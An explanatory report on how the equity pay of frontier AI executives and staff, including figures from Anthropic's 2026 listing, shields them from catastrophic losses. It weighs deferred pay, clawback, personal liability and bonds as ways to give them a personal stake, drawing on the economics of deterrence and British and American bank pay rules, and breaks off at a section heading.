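# Giving AI executives and staff a personal stake in catastrophic losses

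## What do AI executives and staff now stand to gain and to lose?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay their leaders and much of their staff partly in shares, and the rise in AI valuations since 2025 has made thousands of these people rich. Many of them think their products could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, and some think AI could end in human extinction. In a catastrophe short of extinction, most of the loss would fall on people who never owned shares in these companies. Economists call such a cost an externality, and they usually propose making whoever takes the risk pay part of it. Banking regulators and courts have tried this on individuals for years, with mixed results. Whether it could work on the people who build AI depends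 first on what they own and how much of it they could lose in a catastrophe.

### How shares become cash

Equity pay mostly takes one of two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price that the company sets on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to hand over a share later. Both vest, meaning that the employee gains full ownership of them on a schedule. The schedule at American technology companies commonly lasts four years, and employees who leave in the first twelve months, a period known as the cliff, keep none of their equity.

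AI companies have been shortening that wait. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company had dropped the cliff altogether. OpenAI wanted new staff to feel free to take risks, presumably ordinary professional ones, without worrying about losing their jobs before their first shares arrived. Most schemes that tie pay to safety lengthen the time between doing the work and receiving the money, but competition for AI researchers is pushing companies to shorten it.

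Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because no exchange lists them and the company can usually block a transfer. So the larger AI companies hold tender offers, in which staff can sell shares to investors or back to the company. OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic held a tender offer in early 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, investors could not buy the $6 billion of stock they wanted, because employees preferred to keep their shares until the company went public.

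The employees who waited to sell made the better financial choice. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by June, up from $61.5 billion in March 2025. Waiting also left more of their wealth in the company, where they could still lose it if the company did badly. But they were betting on a higher price, so we can infer little from their choice about how they weighed a disaster.

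### Anthropic's listing, and OpenAI's delay

A stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) gives executives and staff a much bigger opportunity to sell their shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling reporters in September that it would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In the meantime OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets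 because of weak demand.

Anthropic's final prospectus gives the best view so far of what AI staff own. It lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under RSUs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At $83 a share, the total is worth $232.5 billion before exercise costs and tax, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Exercising all the options would cost only about $5 billion, at an average price of $2.91 a share, but employees will owe far more in tax. Part of the pool has also not vested, so an employee who left today would forfeit some of it.

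Individual holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, puts the number in the top group lower, at 400 or more. Both estimates come from models, and nobody outside the company has the individual figures. On either estimate, several hundred people who are not founders each have more than $100 million tied to the share price.

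Anthropic's founders stand to gain far more from their shares than from their salaries. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports the pay figures from the company's registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, each earned $654,167 in salary in 2025 and now earn $1.4 million a year. During 2026 each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units (RSUs), worth up to $360 million per person at the listing price, before the cost of exercising the options. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years, and the only condition Gerut reports is that the holder stays at the company. Each of the seven founders already held between 231 and 244 million shares, worth around $20 billion.

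The founders have each turned under 1.5% of their holding into cash. They each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Seven such sales total 23,648,646 shares, which matches the number that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns to selling stockholders. Trading opened at $111.50, and five days later the shares closed at $81.91, a 27% loss for anyone who bought at the open, but the fall did not affect the founders' proceeds.

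Two further facts about the founders complicate any plan to discipline them through their shares. First, they have pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy. Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding, but a founder who means to keep the promise stands to lose only a fifth of the stake, perhaps $4 billion, in personal wealth. Second, the founders could sell or give away nearly all their stock and still keep most of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A company they own holds a single special share in the AI company, which carries 50.1% of those votes and no claim on profits. However, a separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the AI company, elects most of its board.

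Everyone else's sales are subject to a lock-up, a contract that stops insiders from selling for a set time after a listing. Fore reports that staff who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. About 300 million locked-up shares can be sold from 15 December, similar blocks follow on three dates up to 2 February, and a further 1.7 billion are released just after the annual results, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) reports that the founders may sell up to 29% of their holdings after the first-quarter results.

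Lock-ups exist to protect the share price from heavy selling. Each release of shares in this calendar depends on a date or an earnings report, not on how the company's models behave. Within about a year, staff could have turned most of their vested stock into cash in private accounts. Nasdaq requires its listed companies to recover some executive bonuses after an accounting restatement, but that rule doesn't cover safety failures.

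### Where the losses stop

A share's price can rise without limit if the company does well, but it can't fall below zero, however much damage the company does. The same is true of an option's value, because the holder can choose not to exercise the option. Later changes in the share price don't affect money that someone has already made by selling shares.

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth because of limited liability, the rule that they do not owe their company's debts. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage and courts ordered it to pay. The shareholders would lose their $1 trillion. Victims would go without the other $4 trillion unless a government covered it, and they could not collect the difference from an engineer who held stock.

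Limited liability protects people only as owners, so a director who personally did something wrongful can still be sued for it. Two further layers of protection can cover such claims. The first is indemnification, a company's promise to pay the legal costs and liabilities of its directors, officers or staff. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a company pay the damages, fines and settlements that its people owe to outsiders, provided that they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were not working against the company's interests. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, the labour code requires employers to cover losses that ordinary employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. This includes losses from following unlawful orders, unless the employee believed at the time that the order was unlawful.

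The other layer is directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers many personal claims against company leaders. Its most valuable part for an individual pays out when the company cannot, for instance because it is bankrupt. Insurers generally refuse to pay for deliberate fraud or crime once a court has finally established it, and many policies exclude claims for bodily injury and property damage. After a catastrophe, a policy might well pay for an executive's defence against shareholders but pay nothing towards a claim by the families of the dead. Policies also have a payout limit, which could be used up long before the lawsuits ended.

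Together, these protections make two very different disasters look much alike financially to someone inside the company. The table uses the example of an imaginary engineer with $40 million in unsold shares and $4 million in the bank from earlier sales. It leaves out tax and assumes that no claim against the engineer personally succeeds.

| Outcome | Unsold shares | Cash already taken | Engineer's total | Loss to people outside the company |
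|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: the share price triples | $120 million | $4 million | $124 million | None from a disaster |
| Commercial failure: the company goes bankrupt | $0 | $4 million | $4 million | Lenders and suppliers go unpaid |
| Catastrophe: $100 billion of damage, and the company goes bankrupt | $0 | $4 million | $4 million | Up to $100 billion, and lives |

The engineer loses the same $40 million in the second and third rows. Equity gives staff a reason to avoid catastrophe that is strong by the standards of most jobs, but it gives them an equally strong reason to keep the company from going bust, which is a more familiar danger. Shareholders may therefore see a safety measure that slows the company down as a threat to the stock.

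Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company has been asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted to answering that they would not welcome this. The table omits this fourth outcome, in which caution itself makes the shares worthless. The engineer would then be left with $4 million after doing the right thing.

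The third row also presents equity as a stronger incentive than it may be, because it assumes that the catastrophe destroys the company. A smaller catastrophe might barely reduce the company's value. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, so paying a $1 billion bill in full would cost roughly seven cents a share. The average employee's holding would lose about $40,000. Ordinary market movements took about $8 million off the same holding between the close on the first day of trading and the close on 24 November. The share price would probably fall by much more than seven cents, because investors would expect new rules and lost customers. But that larger fall would reflect the harm to the company's prospects, which may have little to do with the harm to the victims.

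Extinction is different because nobody would keep the $4 million, and executives and engineers would die along with everyone else. In one sense, then, they already have everything at stake. But they also have more to gain than people outside the industry, who face the same risk of death without $40 million in shares as compensation.

### Four ways to add to the personal loss

People who want AI leaders to bear more of the downside can draw on four tools:

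- **Deferred pay:** the company holds back part of what it has awarded for several years, and can cancel it before the person receives it (malus) or take it back afterwards (clawback).
- **A senior managers regime:** as in British finance, a regulator approves named people for named responsibilities and can sanction them personally when they fail in them.
- **Personal liability:** courts order leaders to pay damages out of their own money, or convict them of a crime.
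- **A posted bond:** the person lodges money or security in advance and forfeits it if a stated harm or breach occurs.

All four differ from the proposals that have dominated the debate over AI liability, which target the company. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 for strict liability for the most dangerous AI work, together with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would let injured people sue AI developers under product liability law. In each case the firm is the defendant, and individuals lose money only through the stock they still hold. A founder with 1.5% of the shares bears about 1.5% of the loss, and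 an executive who has sold everything bears none. Supporters of company liability can reasonably reply that a firm facing the full cost of its accidents would have every reason to discipline its own people, through pay or dismissal, and would know better than a court whom to blame. But that is true only if the firm can pay, and the worst AI accidents could cost more than any firm has.

Under any approach, a legislature has to decide how much harm an event must cause before special rules apply. California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature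 passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used $500 million for some kinds of harm. These thresholds are low compared with the feared disasters that prompted the laws. They cover a bad industrial accident as well as the end of civilisation, and a penalty large enough to make an executive think hard about an accident could be trivial compared with the harm from a much larger catastrophe.

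## How large must a personal loss be to change a risky decision?

A penalty's effect on a decision depends on how much the person would lose and how likely the penalty is. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a theory of crime on this idea in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Utility covers anything a person values, including pride and a clear conscience. Becker also noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to a change in the punishment.

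Few risky decisions at an AI company are crimes, but the same reasoning applies to them. Take a founder who has to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another three months. Four quantities matter:

- G is the founder's private gain from the riskier choice.
- p is the probability of catastrophe that the riskier choice adds.
- q is the chance that, after a catastrophe, someone imposes the penalty and the founder pays it.
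- L is the founder's loss from paying it.

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so a 1% chance of losing $100 counts the same as losing $1 for certain. The penalty deters such a person when:

p × q × L > G

Suppose the founder has a fortune of $15 billion and would gain $50 million by releasing the model now. If the model causes a catastrophe, it would do $1 trillion of harm, and the founder would have a 50% chance of losing the entire fortune. These numbers are illustrative, though the fortune is similar in size to the roughly $20 billion that each of Anthropic's founders holds.

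| Added chance of catastrophe (p) | Expected penalty (p × q × L) | Expected harm | Does the penalty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $7.5 million | $1 billion | No |
| 0.67% | $50 million | $6.7 billion | The founder is indifferent |
| 1% | $75 million | $10 billion | Yes |

The threshold of about 0.67% is G divided by q × L. It depends on the gain relative to the fortune, so people with much less money can have the same threshold. An engineer with $40 million to lose and a bonus of about $133,000 to gain would also switch at 0.67%. L would have to be $100 billion for the founder to hold back at an added risk of 0.1%.

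### Deterring and pricing

At an added risk of 1%, the penalty is large enough to make the founder wait. But the founder weighs an expected personal loss of $75 million, while the release would impose an expected loss of $10 billion on other people. Whatever the value of p, this founder bears 0.75% of the expected harm. To price the risk, so that the founder bears all of the expected harm, the penalty would have to be $2 trillion, because the founder has only an even chance of paying it.

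The difference matters most for small probabilities. If only the founder gained from an early release, the expected harm would exceed the benefit once p passed 0.005%, but the penalty would deter the founder only once p reached 0.67%. Releases in the wide range between those two figures would be bad for society but still attractive to the founder, and many of the risks that AI companies argue about may fall in that range.

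Full pricing can also block releases that are worth making, because other people usually gain from a new model too. Suppose an early release would bring the world $20 billion of benefits, perhaps through faster medical research, against an expected harm of $10 billion. The release should go ahead on those figures, but a founder who paid for all the harm and received only $50 million of the benefit would refuse. Even the fortune-sized penalty would stop it, since the founder would collect 0.25% of the benefit and bear 0.75% of the harm. A person's incentives match society's only when those two shares are equal. Nobody knows either share well in practice, so a regulator using personal penalties can probably only aim to deter choices that look clearly too dangerous.

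### When the harm is larger than the fortune

A court order for the founder to pay $2 trillion would have no more effect than one for $15 billion. A person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages they owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986), an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, the accident is no worse than one that causes $30,000 of harm. People in this position take part in dangerous activities too often, and they take too little care when they do. Shavell's example of taking part too often is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

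In Shavell's model, the right amount of care minimises the cost of care plus expected accident losses. Under strict liability, someone whose wealth is below a certain level takes no care. Above that level, care rises with wealth.

In the model, the negligence rule leads a person with the same fortune to take more caution, because a person who takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a precaution would cost the founder $50 million and cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, it would save the founder $37.5 million in expected penalties, so the founder would skip it. Under negligence, it would remove the whole expected penalty of $75 million, so the founder would pay for it. However, Shavell assumes that the court knows what proper care is. Experts disagree about that for frontier AI, and the negligence rule adds less incentive when a founder cannot tell in advance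 which precautions will satisfy a court.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose distinguishing injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are not caught, two problems that economists have often lumped together. Inability to pay caps L, the injurer's personal loss, while escaping detection lowers q, the probability of bearing that loss, so the remedies differ. If only half of those responsible are caught, courts can double the damages, provided that the defendants can pay. Once the damages exceed a defendant's wealth, the only ways left to raise the expected penalty are to make payment more certain or to use a nonmonetary punishment, such as prison.

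A financial penalty also has to take money that the person would still have after the catastrophe. If a founder's wealth is nearly all in shares of the company, and the company goes bankrupt, a fine would add very little to the founder's loss. It would add much more to the loss of an executive who sold their shares years earlier and bought property and government bonds.

Insurance turns an unpayable loss into a premium, but it does not reliably solve the problem. Shavell's person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would not otherwise have paid. Below some level of wealth, even people who dislike risk rationally buy no cover. If they do buy it, they take proper care only when the insurer can observe how careful they are and charge accordingly.

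*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that insurance should be compulsory for AI developers, as it is for American nuclear plants. The proposal applies to companies and caps their liability. Trout doubts that liability far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mostly make them scale back their work. If that is right, the gap between $200 billion and $1 trillion matters less for precautions than pricing calculations imply, though it still matters for whether anyone should build the system.

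### People who do not fit the formula

Real founders, like most people, are risk-averse. They dislike losing everything far more than they enjoy a small gain, so a given penalty deters them more than it would if they were risk-neutral. *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) cites experiments that put the usual measure of risk aversion at about two-thirds, where zero means risk-neutral. If the founder in the worked case were that risk-averse, and the penalty left them with $100 million, the threshold would fall from 0.67% to roughly 0.27%.

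This is a useful improvement, but it may not apply to AI executives and staff. The experiments mostly involve modest sums, and Noe and Young warn that such measurements are unreliable. Anthropic's founders have sold under 1.5% of their shares, which doesn't suggest that they greatly fear losing their fortunes. Noe and Young add that jobs where negligence is hard to detect will attract people who mind risk less, and that applicants have reason to hide their tolerance for risk.

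Overconfidence works in the opposite direction, because the p in the formula is the founder's own estimate of the added risk. If the true added risk is 1% and the founder believes it is 0.1%, the expected penalty looks like $7.5 million and the release goes ahead. If the founder is sure that nothing will go wrong, no increase in L will prevent the release. Trout thinks this error is likely to be common at the top of the industry because of the winner's curse. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, and the most successful AI developers are likewise likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfident founders among the forces that push care below its proper level. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which stands to gain if legislators accept this argument, but that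 does not affect the argument's logic.

Many people also share these decisions. If each of ten executives can veto a release, the formula applies in full to each of them, and the most cautious one decides. If a majority is enough, one executive's refusal may hardly change the chance of catastrophe. A leader who expects a competitor to release an equally dangerous model next month could think the same of a refusal by the whole company. Losses that fall on everyone, such as a collapse in the share price, do little to change the vote of someone who expects to have little effect on the outcome. A penalty only for those who approved the release works better in these cases, because an executive can avoid it by refusing, even if the others go ahead.

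The company can undo some of this by paying people to accept the risk. In the worked case, at an added risk of 1%, the founder is $25 million worse off. If an early release is worth $3 billion to the company, its board could make up the difference with a bonus costing about 1% of that value.

Motives other than money also matter. A founder who would pay $1 billion to be the first to build a historic technology has a G of at least $1 billion, which raises the threshold to about 13%. Some leaders believe that their own company is the safest and that delay would hand the lead to someone worse, so they may see a release as a duty. A pledge to give 80% of the fortune to charity would raise the threshold to 3.3% if the founder worries only about losing the remainder. Penalties may be unnecessary for people who would be horrified to cause mass deaths and who believe the danger is real, because they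 already have a strong reason to be careful.

### Paying for disasters that do not happen

So far the founder has known which choice was careful. Much safety work is harder to judge because it consists of looking for problems that may not exist. Noe and Young compare two employees to show why this work is expensive to motivate. Each can make an effort that costs them the equivalent of £10,000.

Suppose a scientist's effort creates a 1% chance of a valuable invention. The employer can promise £1 million if the invention appears, which costs £10,000 on average and is just enough to compensate the scientist for the effort. Now suppose a bank's risk manager can, with the same effort, remove a 1% chance that the bank collapses. The bank must also offer £1 million, forfeited in a collapse, because the effort only raises the manager's chance of keeping the money from 99% to 100%. A careful manager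 therefore always receives the £1 million, for effort that £10,000 would compensate. With the risk aversion found in experiments, the payment falls to about £330,000, which is still 33 times the cost of the effort. Noe and Young conclude that a bank will either overpay its risk managers or do without them.

*Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out the best contract over time for a similar situation. In the model, a manager runs a profitable project that occasionally causes a very large loss to others. The manager's effort makes these losses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Nobody else can see that effort, and the manager benefits privately from skimping on it. Because the manager starts with no cash and has limited liability, the only thing that can be taken away is pay the manager expects to receive later.

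They prove that each loss must reduce this expected future pay by at least the private benefit of skimping divided by the extra probability of a loss that skimping causes. This is the deterrence condition L ≥ G/p again, with a penalty that is certain to follow a loss. The required penalty grows without limit as the added risk approaches zero. For a gain of $50 million, the minimum is $5 billion if the added risk is 1% and $50 billion if it is 0.1%.

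In their best contract, the penalty is the minimum needed to deter skimping. A heavier one would use up expected pay that must remain available to penalize the next loss. The manager's pay is deferred until there has been a long enough run without losses. If a loss leaves the manager with too little at stake for another full penalty, the contract shrinks the project, which reduces the private benefit from skimping and so the penalty needed to deter it. Unless expansion is very cheap, the project can grow only when the manager again has a lot to lose.

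Shrinking the project is perhaps the most useful idea here for AI policy. In the worked case, the added risk is 0.1% and the founder's $15 billion fortune has an even chance of being collected. The founder's expected loss is therefore $7.5 million, enough to offset only 15% of the $50 million private gain on offer. If the private gain rises in proportion to the project's size, as Biais and colleagues assume, the founder should be running a project 15% as large. They advise bank regulators to tie a bank's size to its capital and make managers' pay depend on a long record. For AI developers, the equivalent might be a limit on what a company can train or release until its leaders have enough at risk.

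But in the model, losses recur, someone can afford to cover them, and the contract continues afterwards. An oil company may have several serious accidents during a manager's career, whereas a frontier developer might have only one, after which resizing the project would matter to few of those involved. A manager facing a 0.1% annual risk will very probably go a decade without an accident whether or not they are careful, so a good record is weak evidence of care.

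### Skill and luck look alike

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how easily a fund manager can manufacture a good record. In its example, a man named Oz raises $100 million and sells contracts that pay out if an event with a 10% probability occurs within the year. He keeps all the money in safe government bonds. There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and the fund grows by 15.5%, compared with the 4% the bonds alone would have earned. If the event does happen, the investors lose nearly everything. Although Oz has no skill, he has a 59% chance of surviving five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time exceed $19 million.

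Foster and Young prove more generally that an unskilled manager can match any run of above-market returns with a probability of one divided by the compounded excess return. Beating the market by 3% a year for ten years compounds to 1.34, so an unskilled manager can match that record 74% of the time. Noe and Young calculate that an investor who initially thought a manager was as likely to be skilled as unskilled would need to see the manager beat the market by 8% a year for about 38 years to be 95% sure that the manager was skilled.

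Making the manager invest in the fund does not help much. Oz's bets are fair, so on average they cost him nothing on his own stake, and he still earns fees on everyone else's. Penalties don't work either, because any penalty that drives out risk-neutral impostors also drives out skilled managers. Suppose each manager must deposit $1 in advance and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who could have earned 34 cents by investing that dollar will want at least 34 cents in fees. An unskilled imitator has a 26% chance of losing the dollar and a 74% chance of collecting the fee, so he also needs a fee of at least 34 cents.

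This last result depends on the skilled manager being able to earn more by investing the money elsewhere. Careful AI executives have no special talent for investing, so they give up only the ordinary return on a deposit, as careless ones do. But careless executives are also more likely to lose the deposit. A penalty could therefore separate careful AI leaders from careless ones, even though it fails with fund managers, as long as p is large enough for that difference in risk to matter.

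The problem of imitation does carry over to AI. A company that skips safety tests can release models sooner and grow faster than a careful rival, and its leaders will look like the better managers until something goes wrong. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop such imitation unless outsiders can also see the fund managers' positions and strategies. For AI, that would mean inspecting how a company tests its models and what risks it accepts, and basing pay partly on the findings.

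### Skin in the game

The best-known argument for personal stakes relies less on calculation. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) propose a moral rule that anyone whose actions could harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. They think this matters most where rare, extreme events cause most of the harm, because nobody can reliably estimate the risk of those events from past data.

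A trader who takes a share of the profit in each good year and leaves after the first bad one can expect nine good years if each year has a 90% chance of being good. If the chance is 99%, the trader can expect 99. The trader's expected pay depends on the number of good years and the average profit in them, but not on the size of the eventual loss. The trader therefore gains by making disasters rarer and larger, even if the average result gets worse.

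They also see personal exposure as a filter. Bad drivers eventually crash and stop endangering others, and a forecaster who bets on bad forecasts goes broke. Their favourite example is Hammurabi's code, the Babylonian law that put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows where the weak points are and can hide them from an inspector, so they think no inspection can replace his fear of the penalty.

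The main gap in the rule, as Shavell's analysis shows, is that exposure to some of the damage may be far too little to change a decision, as it is for the founder who risks $15 billion at an added probability of 0.1%. Taleb and Sandis partly accept this. They say that fund managers need to be invested so heavily that a disaster leaves them worse off overall, and they call the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They also acknowledge research in which overconfident chief executives take more risk while holding large stakes in their own companies, but they reply that such people are more likely to ruin themselves and drop out.

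That reply works for drivers, because a society can survive many crashes while bad drivers leave the road. For AI catastrophes, the filter would usually act after the harm, unless leaders also lost money or their jobs over smaller accidents and near misses. If the catastrophe were extinction, it would not act at all. The builder is also a poor match for a frontier developer, because one builder is answerable for one house, whereas thousands of people contribute to a model that others then adapt and use. Taleb and Sandis concede that penalties fail when nobody can easily identify who caused the harm. For risks to a whole system, they go further and say that some people should never take certain decisions.

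Their claim that no other method can replace personal exposure is harder to accept. Foster and Young's later work suggests that exposure on its own leaves room for gaming, and that outsiders also need to see the risks. An inspector who finds a weak foundation can stop the work while the house is still empty, although builders can deceive inspectors. A penalty for missing safety tests can apply every year, and p is then the chance of getting caught, which is much larger than the tiny probability of a catastrophe.

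## How would deferred pay, malus and clawback work at an AI company?

Large British banks must put part of their senior staff's pay at risk for careless risk management, even when it loses the bank no money. They defer part of each bonus, and can cancel that part before paying it (malus) or recover it afterwards (clawback). AI companies could use the same tools. But regulators designed them around bankers' annual bonuses, and AI staff hold most of their wealth in shares, so some of the rules would be easier to apply than others.

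### British banks defer bonuses for four years

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies its pay rules to "material risk takers". Under the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration* section, these include directors, senior managers, the heads of control functions and important business units, and staff who can approve or veto large loans and trades. Small banks are exempt from deferral, and larger banks are exempt for anyone who earns up to £660,000, if no more than 33% of that is variable pay. An AI version of the list would probably cover whoever can approve a training run, release a model or weaken its safeguards.

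A bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. On a bonus of £2 million, the minimum deferral is £1,068,000, and the banker can receive at most £267,000 of it a year. At least half of all variable pay must be in shares or similar securities.

During the deferral period, the bank should cut deferred pay if it has reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, if the bank or the person's business unit suffers a material downturn, or if risk management materially fails. A downturn alone does not justify clawback. The bank can recover money for at least seven years after the award, and it can extend this to ten years or more for its most senior managers if an investigation has begun. It must make all reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount, which depends partly on how close the person was to the failure.

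Under PRA guidance updated in October 2025, banks should consider cutting the pay of people who could reasonably have known about a failure and did nothing, and of the senior staff who set the bank's culture. They should freeze a person's unvested awards during an investigation. They can also cut awards from years unconnected with the failure, because misconduct can take years to surface. A failure of risk management can justify a cut even if the bank loses nothing. The equivalent at an AI company might be releasing a model without running the promised tests, which a board could penalise before anyone got hurt.

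Until October 2025, the highest-paid senior managers waited seven years for their full bonus and received none of the deferred part before the third year. They then had to keep any shares for another six to twelve months. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority cut the wait to four years, with payments from the first year. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes this as a cut from eight years to four, because it counts the holding period.

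The regulators wanted British banks to compete better for staff, and hoped they would stop moving pay into fixed salaries, which are harder to cut when something goes wrong. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cites an internal analysis of how long bad decisions take to come to light. Fewer than half of the adverse outcomes had emerged within three years, and 70% within four. On those figures, about 30% would surface after a bank had paid out the last of the deferred money. The bank would then have to use clawback, or cut a later bonus if the person still worked there. Nobody has a comparable record of how long bad decisions take to come to light in frontier AI.

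### American rules concentrate on accounting errors

The main American clawback rule has applied to Anthropic since it listed in November. Under rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a listed company that has to correct its accounts must recover the excess bonuses it paid its executives. Suppose an executive received $3 million because reported revenue hit a target, but would have received $2 million on the corrected figures. The company must recover $1 million, even if the executive did nothing wrong and has already paid tax on the money. The rule covers the previous three financial years and includes former executives. It does not cover rank-and-file employees, whom Congress meant to leave out, according to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022).

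A safety failure would not trigger the rule unless it led the company to correct its accounts, and even then much AI pay would be exempt. The rule covers only incentive pay, which the SEC defines as pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price. Shares that vest only because someone stays in the job do not count, which probably excludes the restricted stock units that Dario and Daniela Amodei received in 2026.

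The rule stops a company from indemnifying executives for the pay it recovers, but its treatment of insurance is less clear. The National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) pointed out that the text never mentions insurance, while the accounting firm Crowe, in *Accounting restatement*, reads it as barring companies from insuring executives against the loss or reimbursing their premiums. British banks must also make staff promise not to undermine the pay rules with personal hedges or insurance.

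An older American law, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, allows clawback from chief executives and finance chiefs when misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts, even if the misconduct was not theirs. In *SEC Obtains $2.8 Million Faultless Clawback from CEO Under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304*, the law firm Cooley describes a settlement with a former chief executive whom the SEC had not charged with misconduct.

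Congress also ordered something closer to the British system, but regulators have never finalized the rules. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told six agencies to write joint rules by April 2011 against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial firms with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016. In 2024 four of them proposed the 2016 text again, without the Federal Reserve or the SEC (bankregblog, *The Third Attempt at Section 956*, 2024). One of the four, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew the proposal in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC withdraws proposed rules on brokered deposits, corporate governance, executive pay*, 2025).

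The proposed 2016 Dodd-Frank rules would make the largest financial institutions defer 60% of senior executives' incentive pay, and 50% of other significant risk-takers', for at least four years. Firms could also recover pay for seven years after it vested (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Latham explains Proposed Rules on Dodd-Frank Incentive Compensation Requirements for Financial Institutions*). JD Supra's *Take Two* (2016) lists the triggers for recovery as fraud, misconduct that does the firm significant harm, and deliberate misrepresentation of the information used to set pay.

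| | British bank rules | SEC rule 10D-1 | Section 956 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Material risk takers at larger banks | Executive officers of listed companies | Senior executives and significant risk-takers at large financial firms |
| Minimum deferral | 40% to 60% of the bonus for four years | None | 50% to 60% for four years at the largest firms |
| Recovery period | Seven years from the award, and sometimes ten or more | Three financial years before the correction | Seven years after vesting |
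| Recovery triggers | Misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management | Corrected accounts | Harmful misconduct, fraud or misrepresentation |
| Status | In force | In force | Unfinished |

In *Bank Regulation* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on all six regulators to finish the section 956 rule. By March 2026 they had not, and the SEC had told the GAO that it saw no need for further action. The GAO had examined three banks that failed in early 2023. Between January 2021 and March 2023, their top executives received about $130 million in stock awards and disposed of about $214 million of stock. One of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed. Even the section 956 proposal would have required proof of misconduct, fraud or misrepresentation before a bank recovered vested pay, so bad judgement alone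 would not have been enough.

### Wells Fargo took back more than the law required

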